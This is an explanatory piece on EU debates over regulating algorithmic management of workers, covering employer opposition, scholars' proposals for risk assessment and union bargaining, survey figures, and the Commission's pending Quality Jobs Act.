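BusinessEurope, the main federation of European employers, has opposed a separate EU law on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, monitor or evaluate workers. It argues that the AI Act, the GDPR and existing labour law already cover the risks. Employers also have reason to complain about the AI Act's incentives, because a company that trains a model on its own data and checks it carefully against later performance has to meet the high-risk duties, while one that adds up logins using arbitrary weights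 may avoid them.

Supporters of stronger workers' rights also object that the AI Act doesn't cover management software outside its definition of AI. The labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) make this point in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, and add that a system can comply with data-protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or put people under excessive pressure. They cite an October 2026 survey of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU, in which 42% used AI or algorithmic management and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses. If the 36% refers only to companies that use such systems, it amounts to about 15% of those surveyed.

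Aloisi and De Stefano want rules for all sectors and technologies. Employers would have to assess the risks before introducing a system and while using it, offer an independent human review and suspend any system that causes harm. They would remain responsible for software from outside suppliers, and unions could bargain over its design and introduction. Aloisi and De Stefano mention an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality while preserving the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to show that consultation would work generally, but the result suggests that it needn't cancel out the benefits of new software.

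The European Commission has been preparing a proposal called the Quality Jobs Act. money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026) describes the use of AI and algorithms to manage staff as one of the proposal's most important chapters. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December 2026, but it doesn't appear to have done so by 5 December. Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, fears the political climate will lead to weaker rules, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states will still have to agree on the proposal after the Commission adopts it, so employees are unlikely to benefit before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.
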